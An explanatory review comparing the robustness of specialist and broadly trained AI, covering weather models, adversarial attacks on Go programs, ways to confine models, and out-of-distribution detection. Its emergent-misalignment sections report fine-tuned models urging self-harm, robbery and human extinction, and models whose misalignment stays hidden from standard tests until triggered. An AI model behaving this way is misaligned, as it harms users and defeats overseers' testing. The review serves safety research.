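AI weather models are specialist models that are unusually easy to check. Researchers can compare each forecast with the weather that followed, and because the main training data are public, they know which conditions a model has learned from. Most models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. An AI model takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six or twelve hours later, and then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next step. Conventional forecasting instead solves equations of motion for the air.

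On average, AI models now forecast the weather better than physics-based models do. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 papers, notes that the AI model GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures. HRES is the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). But such measures average over the whole globe and every day of the test period, so they give little weight to the storms and heatwaves that people most need warning of.

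### Removing the strongest storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can forecast a storm stronger than any it has learned from. The team used FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little computing power to train. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centers, so the team removed from the 1979 to 2015 ERA5 data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5.

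As a control, the team removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones. Two more training sets lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. The team trained five models on each of the four reduced sets and five on the full data, then tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, which had pressures below 970 hPa.

The models trained on the full data and the control data forecast the 20 cyclones fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The models trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast started with a cyclone already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, but these models forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong.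 They matched the other models on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones, so the usual tests would have missed the problem.

Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped a great deal. The models trained without the western Pacific's strong cyclones still forecast that every test storm there would intensify, and did about as well as the fully trained models on 3 of the 13. Strong storms from outside the tropics did not help, although the training data contained many with equally low pressure. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapor. Training on clip art similarly helped Kempf and colleagues' image models with sketches but not with rough doodles. In both cases, varied examples helped only when they resembled the new case in relevant ways.

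### Dubai's record rainfall

In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours. The highest total for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. A third model, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead.

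The researchers suspected that GraphCast had learned from similar storms elsewhere, a process they call translocation. To test this, they trained GraphCast further on data in which similar storms outside Dubai never produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly and its global scores barely changed.

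This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns in one region to another, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate from milder storms. The altered data taught the model that even very wet storms never exceed 30 mm, which would probably have lowered its forecast regardless of how it had produced the original one.

A model can also fail on rare events that resemble ones in its training data. For the five heaviest rainfalls of this type in the Northern Hemisphere between 2020 and 2023, GraphCast predicted peaks of 30 to 60 mm, but the actual peaks were 90 mm or more, even though its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Part of the shortfall comes from smoothing. Training penalizes a model twice for putting heavy rain in slightly the wrong place, once where the rain fell and once where it was wrongly predicted, so training favors blurred forecasts.

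### Who forecasts records better?

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, using temperatures and winds from 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for their grid cell and calendar month. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. Across all weather, GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, mostly did better than HRES. But on the records, HRES had smaller errors than all three at nearly every forecast length, and the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken.

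HRES calculates the weather from physical equations, which still apply when temperatures exceed past maximums. Its lead therefore shows a danger of learning only from limited records. But HRES is not a broadly trained neural network, so its lead is not evidence that pretraining on broader data would remove that danger.

The type of forecast may also explain part of HRES's lead. The three AI models each give a single forecast. GraphCast was trained to minimize squared error, which rewards predicting the average outcome. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimize absolute error, which rewards predicting the median. Both the average and the median are usually well short of the extremes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 34°C or 40°C, a forecast of 37°C minimizes the expected squared error. A model like GraphCast would therefore be three degrees too cold on the days that reach 40°C,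 even if its probabilities were exactly right. HRES simulates one possible future, so it would reach 40°C about half the time.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing ensembles, sets of about 50 forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. It tests two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but the AI ensembles still gave better probabilities for records.

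The size of the AI models' lead depends on which temperature data they are checked against. ERA5 contains about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the operational analysis, which the AI models had also trained on. The results against ERA5 were mixed. Against 5,778 weather stations, the AI models led again, but by less. About half of the station records were hotter than all their forecasts, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

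The dispute is harder to settle for single-answer models. Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature at which a forecast counted as predicting a record, which should help a model that is merely too cautious. HRES still raised fewer false alarms than GraphCast for the same share of records caught. But Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied the same kind of statistical correction to every model and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES in most settings, even at record levels. They fitted the correction to the same forecasts they then scored, so they measured how much information the forecasts contained, not how useful a corrected forecast would have been at the time.

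Zhang's and Wessel's teams both defined records by place and month, and a record warm night in January may be ordinary weather a few hundred miles south. Many of these records therefore fall within the range of conditions in a global model's training data. Sun and colleagues' first experiment was a harder test, because it removed strong cyclones anywhere in the world from the training data. An AI model could do well on local records and still fail on a storm without precedent anywhere.

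### Forecasting cyclones now

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 2025. The best was FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, which forecast a cyclone's position better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. The two AI models tested on the 2025 season also had a larger lead around cyclones than over the globe as a whole, the opposite of what one would expect if they worked well only in ordinary weather.

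The AI models forecast peak winds that were too weak, while the physics ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. The reference winds came from ECMWF's own system, however, which may favor its ensemble. The spread of the AI forecasts also did not match their real uncertainty. Because the study included only storms that had already happened, it cannot show how often the models would predict a cyclone that never forms. Storms of this strength occur every year, so the study tests rare conditions more than unprecedented ones.

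More suitable training data seem to correct forecasts of cyclone winds that are too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from a database of past cyclones as well as from global weather data. Its developers report that it forecasts intensity better than specialized regional physics models do, and forecasts positions more than a day further ahead than the best global models. It has run live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it. The model improved, again, because its training data covered cyclone intensity better, and it did so while remaining a weather model.

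Results on individual rare events are mixed. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics models overall but did worse on the few that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), ECMWF's developers report that AIFS forecast the January 2025 snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast ten days ahead, earlier than the physics model, although nothing in its training data closely resembled the storm.

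Messori and colleagues conclude that physics models are generally still better at forecasting record-breaking events and the peak strength of very intense ones. However, their review excluded preprints, and almost all the studies of record-breaking events it covers tested AI models that produce a single forecast rather than an ensemble. When newer work is included, the best AI ensembles appear to lead in forecasting record heat and cyclone paths. There is less evidence for record wind and rain. Messori and colleagues found the most consistent gains from combining methods, such as using machine learning to correct physics forecasts.

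Daily checking helps less with the rarest events. A forecaster collects millions of comparisons in a year, but Sun and colleagues had only 20 Category 5 cyclones from six years. If a model forecast all 20 correctly, its failure rate on such storms could still be as high as 14%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. Developers may also replace the model before another 20 occur.

Researchers can try to generate more examples of rare conditions. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting conditions in a weather model until the simulated storm headed toward the US East Coast with a lower central pressure than Hurricane Sandy. Such storms could be used as training data or tests if the weather model that produces them is reliable in these conditions.

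### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and had access to the moves that copy would play in any position, but not to its internal workings.

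An early version of the attacker got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. This version won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked this tactic and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

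This attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker loses to amateur Go players. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, including one in which the program started with a nine-stone advantage. Other players have since used the strategy to beat several other leading programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

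### Three attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against it in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also tried two defenses of their own. One was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The other was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

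| Defense | Positions the defender examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates come from several attackers, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. The attacker with the 91% win rate used a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The others used variations on the ring. These look alike to a human and are equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to stop one often lost to the next. This is close to what brittleness means, since even amateurs can handle these positions.

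The defenses did make attacks harder, and they worked well against attacks the defender had already seen. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying cause, because a program that meets only opponents like itself may never explore such positions. If so, KataGo's training was narrow in its range of opponents, not because of its task, and more varied opponents might help. Neither study tested that or compared KataGo with a broadly trained system. Image classifiers and language models also fail on inputs designed to fool them, so the Go results are not evidence that a general model would be safer.

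### Rare conditions and chosen ones

A record heatwave is rare and happens regardless of a model's weak points, whereas an opponent deliberately looks for them. A Go program that mishandles a kind of position that arises by chance in one game in a million would almost certainly pass 3,000 test games, and the flaw would rarely affect ordinary users. But an opponent who can steer the game into that position makes it come up nearly every time. The share of unfamiliar cases in the formula for the total failure rate then rises from almost zero to almost one, even though the program hasn't changed.

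Testers therefore learn little about deliberate attacks from random samples of past use. They have to attack the system themselves, and a failed attack shows only that one method did not work. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers won 4% of games against the nine-round defender when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. A tester who stopped there might have approved the defense, but another attacker won 42% of games even when the defender examined 16 times as many positions.

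El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that general models give attackers more opportunities. Go is a narrow task that gives them very few, since an attacker can only place a stone or pass, but the attacks still succeeded. For a specialist system, whether anyone gains when it fails may matter more than how narrow its task is. Few people have a reason to fool a weather model or a hospital's X-ray classifier, but a program that screens payments for fraud faces people who will keep trying until something gets through.

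## Can a broadly trained model be confined to a narrow task?

Broad training tends to make a model more robust, and a narrow task makes a system easier to test. A developer might hope to get both by training a model broadly and then confining it to one job. Toyota's fine-tuned robot controllers show that broad training can help with a single task, and Drexler also expects broad knowledge to be useful for bounded tasks. Developers can confine a model in several ways, but each leaves in place some of what the model learned outside the task.

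| Method | What the developer does | What it narrows | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on one task | The model's usual behavior | Other skills, often weakened but easy to revive |
| Distillation | Trains a new model to copy the general one's outputs on chosen inputs | What the new model learns | Any bad habits that the outputs pass on |
| Pruning | Deletes the parts of the network that matter least to the task | The network's size and some of its skills | Skills that share parts with the wanted one |
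| Filtering the training data | Removes documents on chosen topics before training | Knowledge of those topics | Every topic not on the list |
| Restricting inputs and outputs | Blocks requests and answers outside the task | What users can reach | The whole model |

### Why a narrow skill may need broad data

A developer could avoid leftovers from broad training by training only on the narrow task, but some tasks may be too hard to learn that way. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial example using parity, which is whether a list of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each input has a few control bits followed by many task bits. Each control bit stands for the simple skill of finding the parity of certain task bits. When several control bits are on, the network has to find the parity of all the task bits they cover, taken together.

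In a small version, skill A could cover task bits 1 and 4, and skill B bits 2 and 6. Suppose the six task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1. With only A on, the relevant bits are 1 and 1, so the answer is even. With only B on, they are 0 and 1, so the answer is odd. With both on, they are 1, 0, 1 and 1, which contain three 1s, so the answer is odd. A network that already has both skills can reach this answer by combining "even" and "odd", without counting the 1s in all four bits.

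The real experiment had 64 task bits and four simple skills covering four bits each, so the composite task depended on 16 bits, which the network had to learn to identify. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Finding most of the bits doesn't help either, because a network that uses 15 of the 16 correct bits is still wrong half the time.

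When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks only on the composite task, none learned it within 2 billion examples. When they added the four simple tasks in equal shares, 27 of 40 learned it, usually within 200 million examples. Only a fifth of those examples were of the composite task, so the successful networks needed far fewer examples of it. Networks with two internal layers also learned much faster than networks with one, even when the team widened the single layer to match the two-layer networks' total size. This fits the idea that one layer learns the simple skills and the next combines them.

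Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. They also note that developers in many fields train good models on data from their own field alone. The extra data in their experiment covered only the four components of the target skill, so it was not very broad. A company building an X-ray classifier might similarly benefit from first teaching it to recognize ribs and lungs, which is much narrower than training it on the whole web.

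### Cutting a general model down

If a developer needs a general model, pruning might remove the skills that the job doesn't require. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two composite parity tasks and their components, then tried to preserve the ability to do one composite task while removing the ability to do the other. They scored each internal node by how much deleting it changed the network's error on the task they wanted to keep, and removed the lowest-scoring nodes first.

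Pruning quickly reduced accuracy on the wanted task, but 1,000 more steps of training on that task could restore it. That is too few steps to learn the task from nothing, so some of the original machinery must have survived. Even after the team had pruned as much as it could without losing the wanted skill, a little training could often restore some of the unwanted skill too. The two skills were entangled, meaning that they relied on some of the same nodes. The amount of entanglement varied with the random starting values, and in some networks pruning did remove the unwanted skill permanently.

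The team got better results by first training the network on the wanted task with a penalty that pushes all of a node's weights toward zero together. The team could then prune more nodes, and could not revive the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

More realistic tests showed that pruning is efficient, but not that it makes a model narrow. In one test, the narrow task was to recognize only even handwritten digits. To reach 97% accuracy, pruned versions of a general digit network needed fewer nodes or fewer examples than networks trained from scratch or by distillation. In another test, the team pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, and retrained it to predict Python code. For a given size and accuracy, this took less Python data than training a new model from scratch or distilling a larger Llama model. The comparison doesn't count the data already used to train Llama-3.2-1B.

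Deleting parts of Llama at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. Llama therefore doesn't seem to keep its Python skills in a separate set of parts, or at least not one that this method can find. Michaud and colleagues did not measure what else the pruned digit and Python models could still do, so a tester can't assume that either lost its other skills.

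### Copying, filtering and blocking

Distillation may get around entanglement, because the new model copies the old one's outputs and not its internal parts. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes training new models, from random starting values, to copy models in which researchers have suppressed a skill, such as a language or some kinds of arithmetic. As the title indicates, the copies relearn the skill less readily than the originals do. But a model's outputs can also pass on traits the developer didn't intend to copy. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite work by Alex Cloud and colleagues in which harmful tendencies passed from one model to another through distillation.

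Developers can filter training data to try to stop a model from learning something. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models knew much less about the topic and did as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, over ten times as much as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training.

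However, the filtered models could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering also works by exclusion, so it suits a developer who wants to remove one dangerous subject. To confine a model to summarizing medical letters, a developer would have to list everything else it might learn. Much of that material may also make the model robust.

Blocking requests and answers outside the task is simpler, and a company can do it for any model it runs on its own servers. Blocking doesn't change the model, so the model stays confined only while the block works. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the company publishes the model's weights, other people can modify the model however they like.

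### How fine-tuning can damage robustness

Fine-tuning can lose some of the robustness that broad training provided. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting general image models. Full fine-tuning adjusts every layer. Linear probing leaves the layers that extract features from the image unchanged and trains only the last layer, which turns those features into an answer. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on images similar to the fine-tuning data, against 83% for linear probing. On ten tests with images that differed from that data, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%.

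An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the right answer is always 2 × (a + b), and the general model already computes the feature a + b. In the fine-tuning data, b happens to be 0 every time. Linear probing trains only the last layer, which learns to multiply the feature by 2, and this is right for any a and b. Full fine-tuning changes the feature and the multiplier together. If the multiplier starts at 0, training ends with a feature of about 1.6a + b and a multiplier of about 1.25. The result is about 2a + 1.25b, which is correct on the training data but wrong whenever b is not 0.

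Kumar and colleagues proved that this distortion occurs in simple networks and that stopping the training early doesn't prevent it. To reduce it, they trained the last layer first and then the whole network, so the features needed to change less. This method scored 1 point higher than ordinary full fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points higher under distribution shift. Full fine-tuning could still do better than linear probing when the general model's features were poor or the shift was small.

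In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) found a remedy that needs no extra training. They averaged each weight in the original CLIP model with the same weight in a version fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Version of CLIP | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on five altered test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
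| Average of the two | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models works because fine-tuning started from the original and the two remain similar enough to combine. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a useless one.

Wortsman and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models with nearly equal scores on a held-out test can perform differently on other data, as D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers did. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, could change accuracy on the altered sets by as much as 8 points while changing ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points.

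More recent work applies the same idea to robots. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, fine-tuned a general robot controller on 50 to 100 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard or putting plates in a rack. Controllers fine-tuned in standard ways succeeded in about 70% to 80% of attempts in the familiar setting, but in 30% to 50% when the objects, background or camera changed. Averaging their weights with the original controller's raised success in changed settings to over 60% for the plates and nearly 80% for the whiteboard.

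The averaged controllers also did as well as the original on 44 other real-world tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had weakened those skills. This is good for a company that wants a versatile robot, but it would be a problem for one that wants a confined robot, because the method brought back the unwanted skills along with the robustness. Yadav and colleagues were not trying to get robustness without the other skills, so perhaps another method could.

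Averaging models also requires choosing how much of each to use. Yadav and colleagues chose the mix by testing it in one changed setting, then measured success in others. In *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, Buades and Lisani (2026) use data from changed conditions to search for a good mix of image models, and report that the result also does better on shifted datasets not used in the search. A developer without data from changed conditions can't choose the mix as effectively.

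### When a narrow flaw spreads

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model then gave harmful answers to prompts that had nothing to do with programming. It encouraged people to give themselves electric shocks, recommended violent ways of getting money fast and argued for wiping out the human race. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

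The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original team found a rate of 20% on eight questions it had selected because they showed interesting behavior, but 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

Fine-tuning on wrong answers can cause broad misalignment, as fine-tuning on insecure code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Every set caused broad misalignment. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because they are also harder to find in a dataset. Correct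 answers to the same kinds of question did not cause broad misalignment.

Models differ greatly in how easily this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of training on insecure code in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more susceptible.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned 8 open models on each of 13 datasets, then measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, on prompts outside the subject of the fine-tuning. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model became as bad as it could be. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, although part of this may reflect a general loss of ability. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001, possibly because the fine-tuning method adjusted less of its unusual network. The scores showed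 no clear relationship with model size, though the largest model had only 70 billion parameters. When the team trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the scores stayed near zero.

A specialist fine-tuned on sound data therefore probably won't become broadly harmful, though harmless data may not rule it out. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. Of the coherent answers to eight standard questions, 5.9% from the aesthetic model and 4.5% from the scatological model counted as misaligned, similar to the rates in some studies that used malicious data. Nearly a quarter of the aesthetic model's answers were incoherent, so some of the misaligned answers may reflect damage to the model more than malice.

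### Why it spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to a "toxic persona". They looked for patterns of internal activity that grew stronger after fine-tuning on bad answers, and found one associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four open models and traces them to stories about villains and domination in web text. If this is right, the problem comes partly from the broad training, because the model had already learned what a villain is like.

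Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was to the data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They reported the best result from any layer of each network, which makes the correlation look stronger, but many other layers showed the same pattern. Changing the format while keeping the same content, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

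The two accounts are more compatible than Li and colleagues suggest. Wang and colleagues changed the model's behavior by changing its internal activity, which is strong evidence that the pattern they found helps cause the behavior. Li and colleagues show that the effect is uneven, but this could happen if a persona appears more readily on some prompts than on others. Distance may be more useful to testers, who can use it to choose which unrelated prompts to try first.

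Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to excessive training. In their experiments, models learned most of the task before they became misaligned, and stopping at the last safe point kept 93% of the task performance on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried other training schedules and found no strong run that fit the narrow data equally well while producing less broad misalignment. Both results could be right, since stopping early usually means learning the task slightly less well. To know when to stop, the developer also has to test unrelated behavior during training.

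Filtering the initial training data may not prevent a model from becoming misaligned during later fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models with different initial training, including one trained on filtered data. All four, including those that had behaved better beforehand, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three flawed datasets.

### What remains to test or block

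Emergent misalignment matters for confinement because narrow fine-tuning data had broad effects. A held-out programming test would have shown how often the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, but not that it would also give dangerous advice. A developer can't find such changes by testing a system only on its intended task.

Short tests of general behavior can also miss the side effects of narrow fine-tuning. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned on insecure code gave, on average, no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

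Repairing a model can make the remaining problem harder to find. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models could pass the standard tests after such a repair and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original flawed data. Mixing good data with bad had a similar effect. With insecure code as 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when the prompts asked for a format like that of the coding tasks. A specialist system mostly handles inputs that resemble its fine-tuning data, so a hidden flaw triggered by such inputs is especially serious.

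A confined model needs less extra testing when its inputs and outputs restrict it more tightly. The NIH classifier can only give scores for 14 findings, so it can't give anyone dangerous advice, whatever else its networks learned from everyday photographs. Testers can therefore concentrate on whether the scores are right.

A language model that summarizes referral letters is harder to confine, because its output is text and a letter can contain almost anything. The hospital can test the summaries as it would for a narrowly trained model. But if staff can also type requests, the hospital needs a filter to block off-task requests, and it has to test that filter too. The 3/n rule is little help, because the hospital has no past year of off-task requests to sample from, and someone trying to get around the filter would not choose requests at random. If the hospital allows some off-task requests,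 it has to test how the model answers them, and test again whenever the developer fine-tunes the model.

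## Can a system recognize when it is outside the conditions it was tested for?

Harrison.Rad 1.5 is an AI model that drafts radiology reports. When its developers gave it a synthetic X-ray containing an apple-shaped object, it confidently labeled the object a prosthesis, according to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). Out-of-distribution detection methods detect, while a system is running, when an input is unlike its training data. The system can then abstain, either by stopping or by handing the case to a person or another program.

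If a specialist system could reliably detect unfamiliar cases and abstain on them, it would decide only cases like the ones in its tests. Its test results would then apply to the decisions it made, and its brittleness would be a much weaker argument against using it. Without such detection, nobody gets a warning when the test results stop applying.

A detector can miss an unfamiliar case and let it through, or raise a false alarm and stop a familiar one. Most detectors give each case a score and compare it with a cutoff, so moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Researchers often set the cutoff to let 95% of familiar cases through, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, and then count the missed cases.

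### How detectors work

The simplest detectors use a classifier's confidence. The classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the detector stops the case if the highest probability is below a cutoff.

Other detectors measure distance from the training data. Before a network answers, it turns the input into a list of numbers, called features. Engineers run familiar cases through the network and record the average of each feature and how the features vary. The score of a new case is then

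(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the new case's features, μ is the average and Σ records how the features vary, separately and together. This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose there are two unrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A case that is 2 above average on the first feature gets (2/2)² = 1 for it, but a case that is 2 above average on the second gets (2/0.5)² = 16, because familiar cases rarely differ that much.

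A third approach uses reconstruction error. Engineers train a second network to compress familiar inputs into a short code and rebuild them from it. They expect it to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large error triggers an alarm. But such networks can also rebuild unfamiliar inputs well, which keeps the error small. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an image generator trained on ImageNet often accurately restored noisy pictures of textures, which it had never trained on.

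Software can also check measurable conditions, such as a car's location, the weather or the type of scanner. Rules based on these checks are easy to test, but they cover only conditions that someone thought to list. A rule allowing the NIH classifier to read any X-ray taken from an angle found in its training data would have let the Stanford X-rays through, because 38% of the NIH test images were also taken from front to back. A rule allowing only NIH scanners would have blocked them, but it would also have blocked the X-rays from Hanoi, which the classifier ranked more accurately than NIH's own. Some conditions are hard to measure without AI. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a guard for a self-driving car may itself need machine learning to perceive other vehicles.

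A check on the inputs can also miss a case in which only the outcome is unprecedented. Sun and colleagues trained weather models on data without strong cyclones. A rule about air pressure could have caught storms that were already stronger than those in the training data when the forecast began, but not a weak storm that was about to become that strong.

### What a detector is worth

In the earlier example, the specialist fails on 0.1% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones, while the broadly trained system fails on 0.5% and 5%. Without a detector, the specialist is safer only if fewer than about 1.6% of cases are unfamiliar.

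Suppose a detector catches 80% of unfamiliar cases, raises no false alarms, and passes the cases it catches to people who handle them safely. The specialist now decides only 20% of the unfamiliar cases and fails on 30% of those, so its failure rate on unfamiliar cases falls to 6%. Its total failure rate is 0.001 + 0.059p, where p is the share of unfamiliar cases, and the rival's is still 0.005 + 0.045p. The two rates are equal when 0.014p = 0.004, so the specialist is now safer as long as unfamiliar cases make up less than about 29% of the total. If the detector caught more than about 83% of unfamiliar cases, the specialist would be safer at any share.

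Real detectors raise false alarms, and whoever takes over can also fail. Suppose the detector stops 5% of familiar cases as well, and the fallback fails on a share f of everything it receives. The specialist's total failure rate becomes:

(1 − p) × (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05f) + p × (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8f)

| Detector | Fallback's failure rate (f) | Specialist is safer up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.6% unfamiliar |
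| Catches 80%, no false alarms | 0% | 29% |
| Catches 80%, 5% false alarms | 0% | 29% |
| Catches 80%, 5% false alarms | 2% | 10.5% |
| Catches 80%, 5% false alarms | 5% | 3.0% |
| Catches 80%, 5% false alarms | 10% | Never safer |

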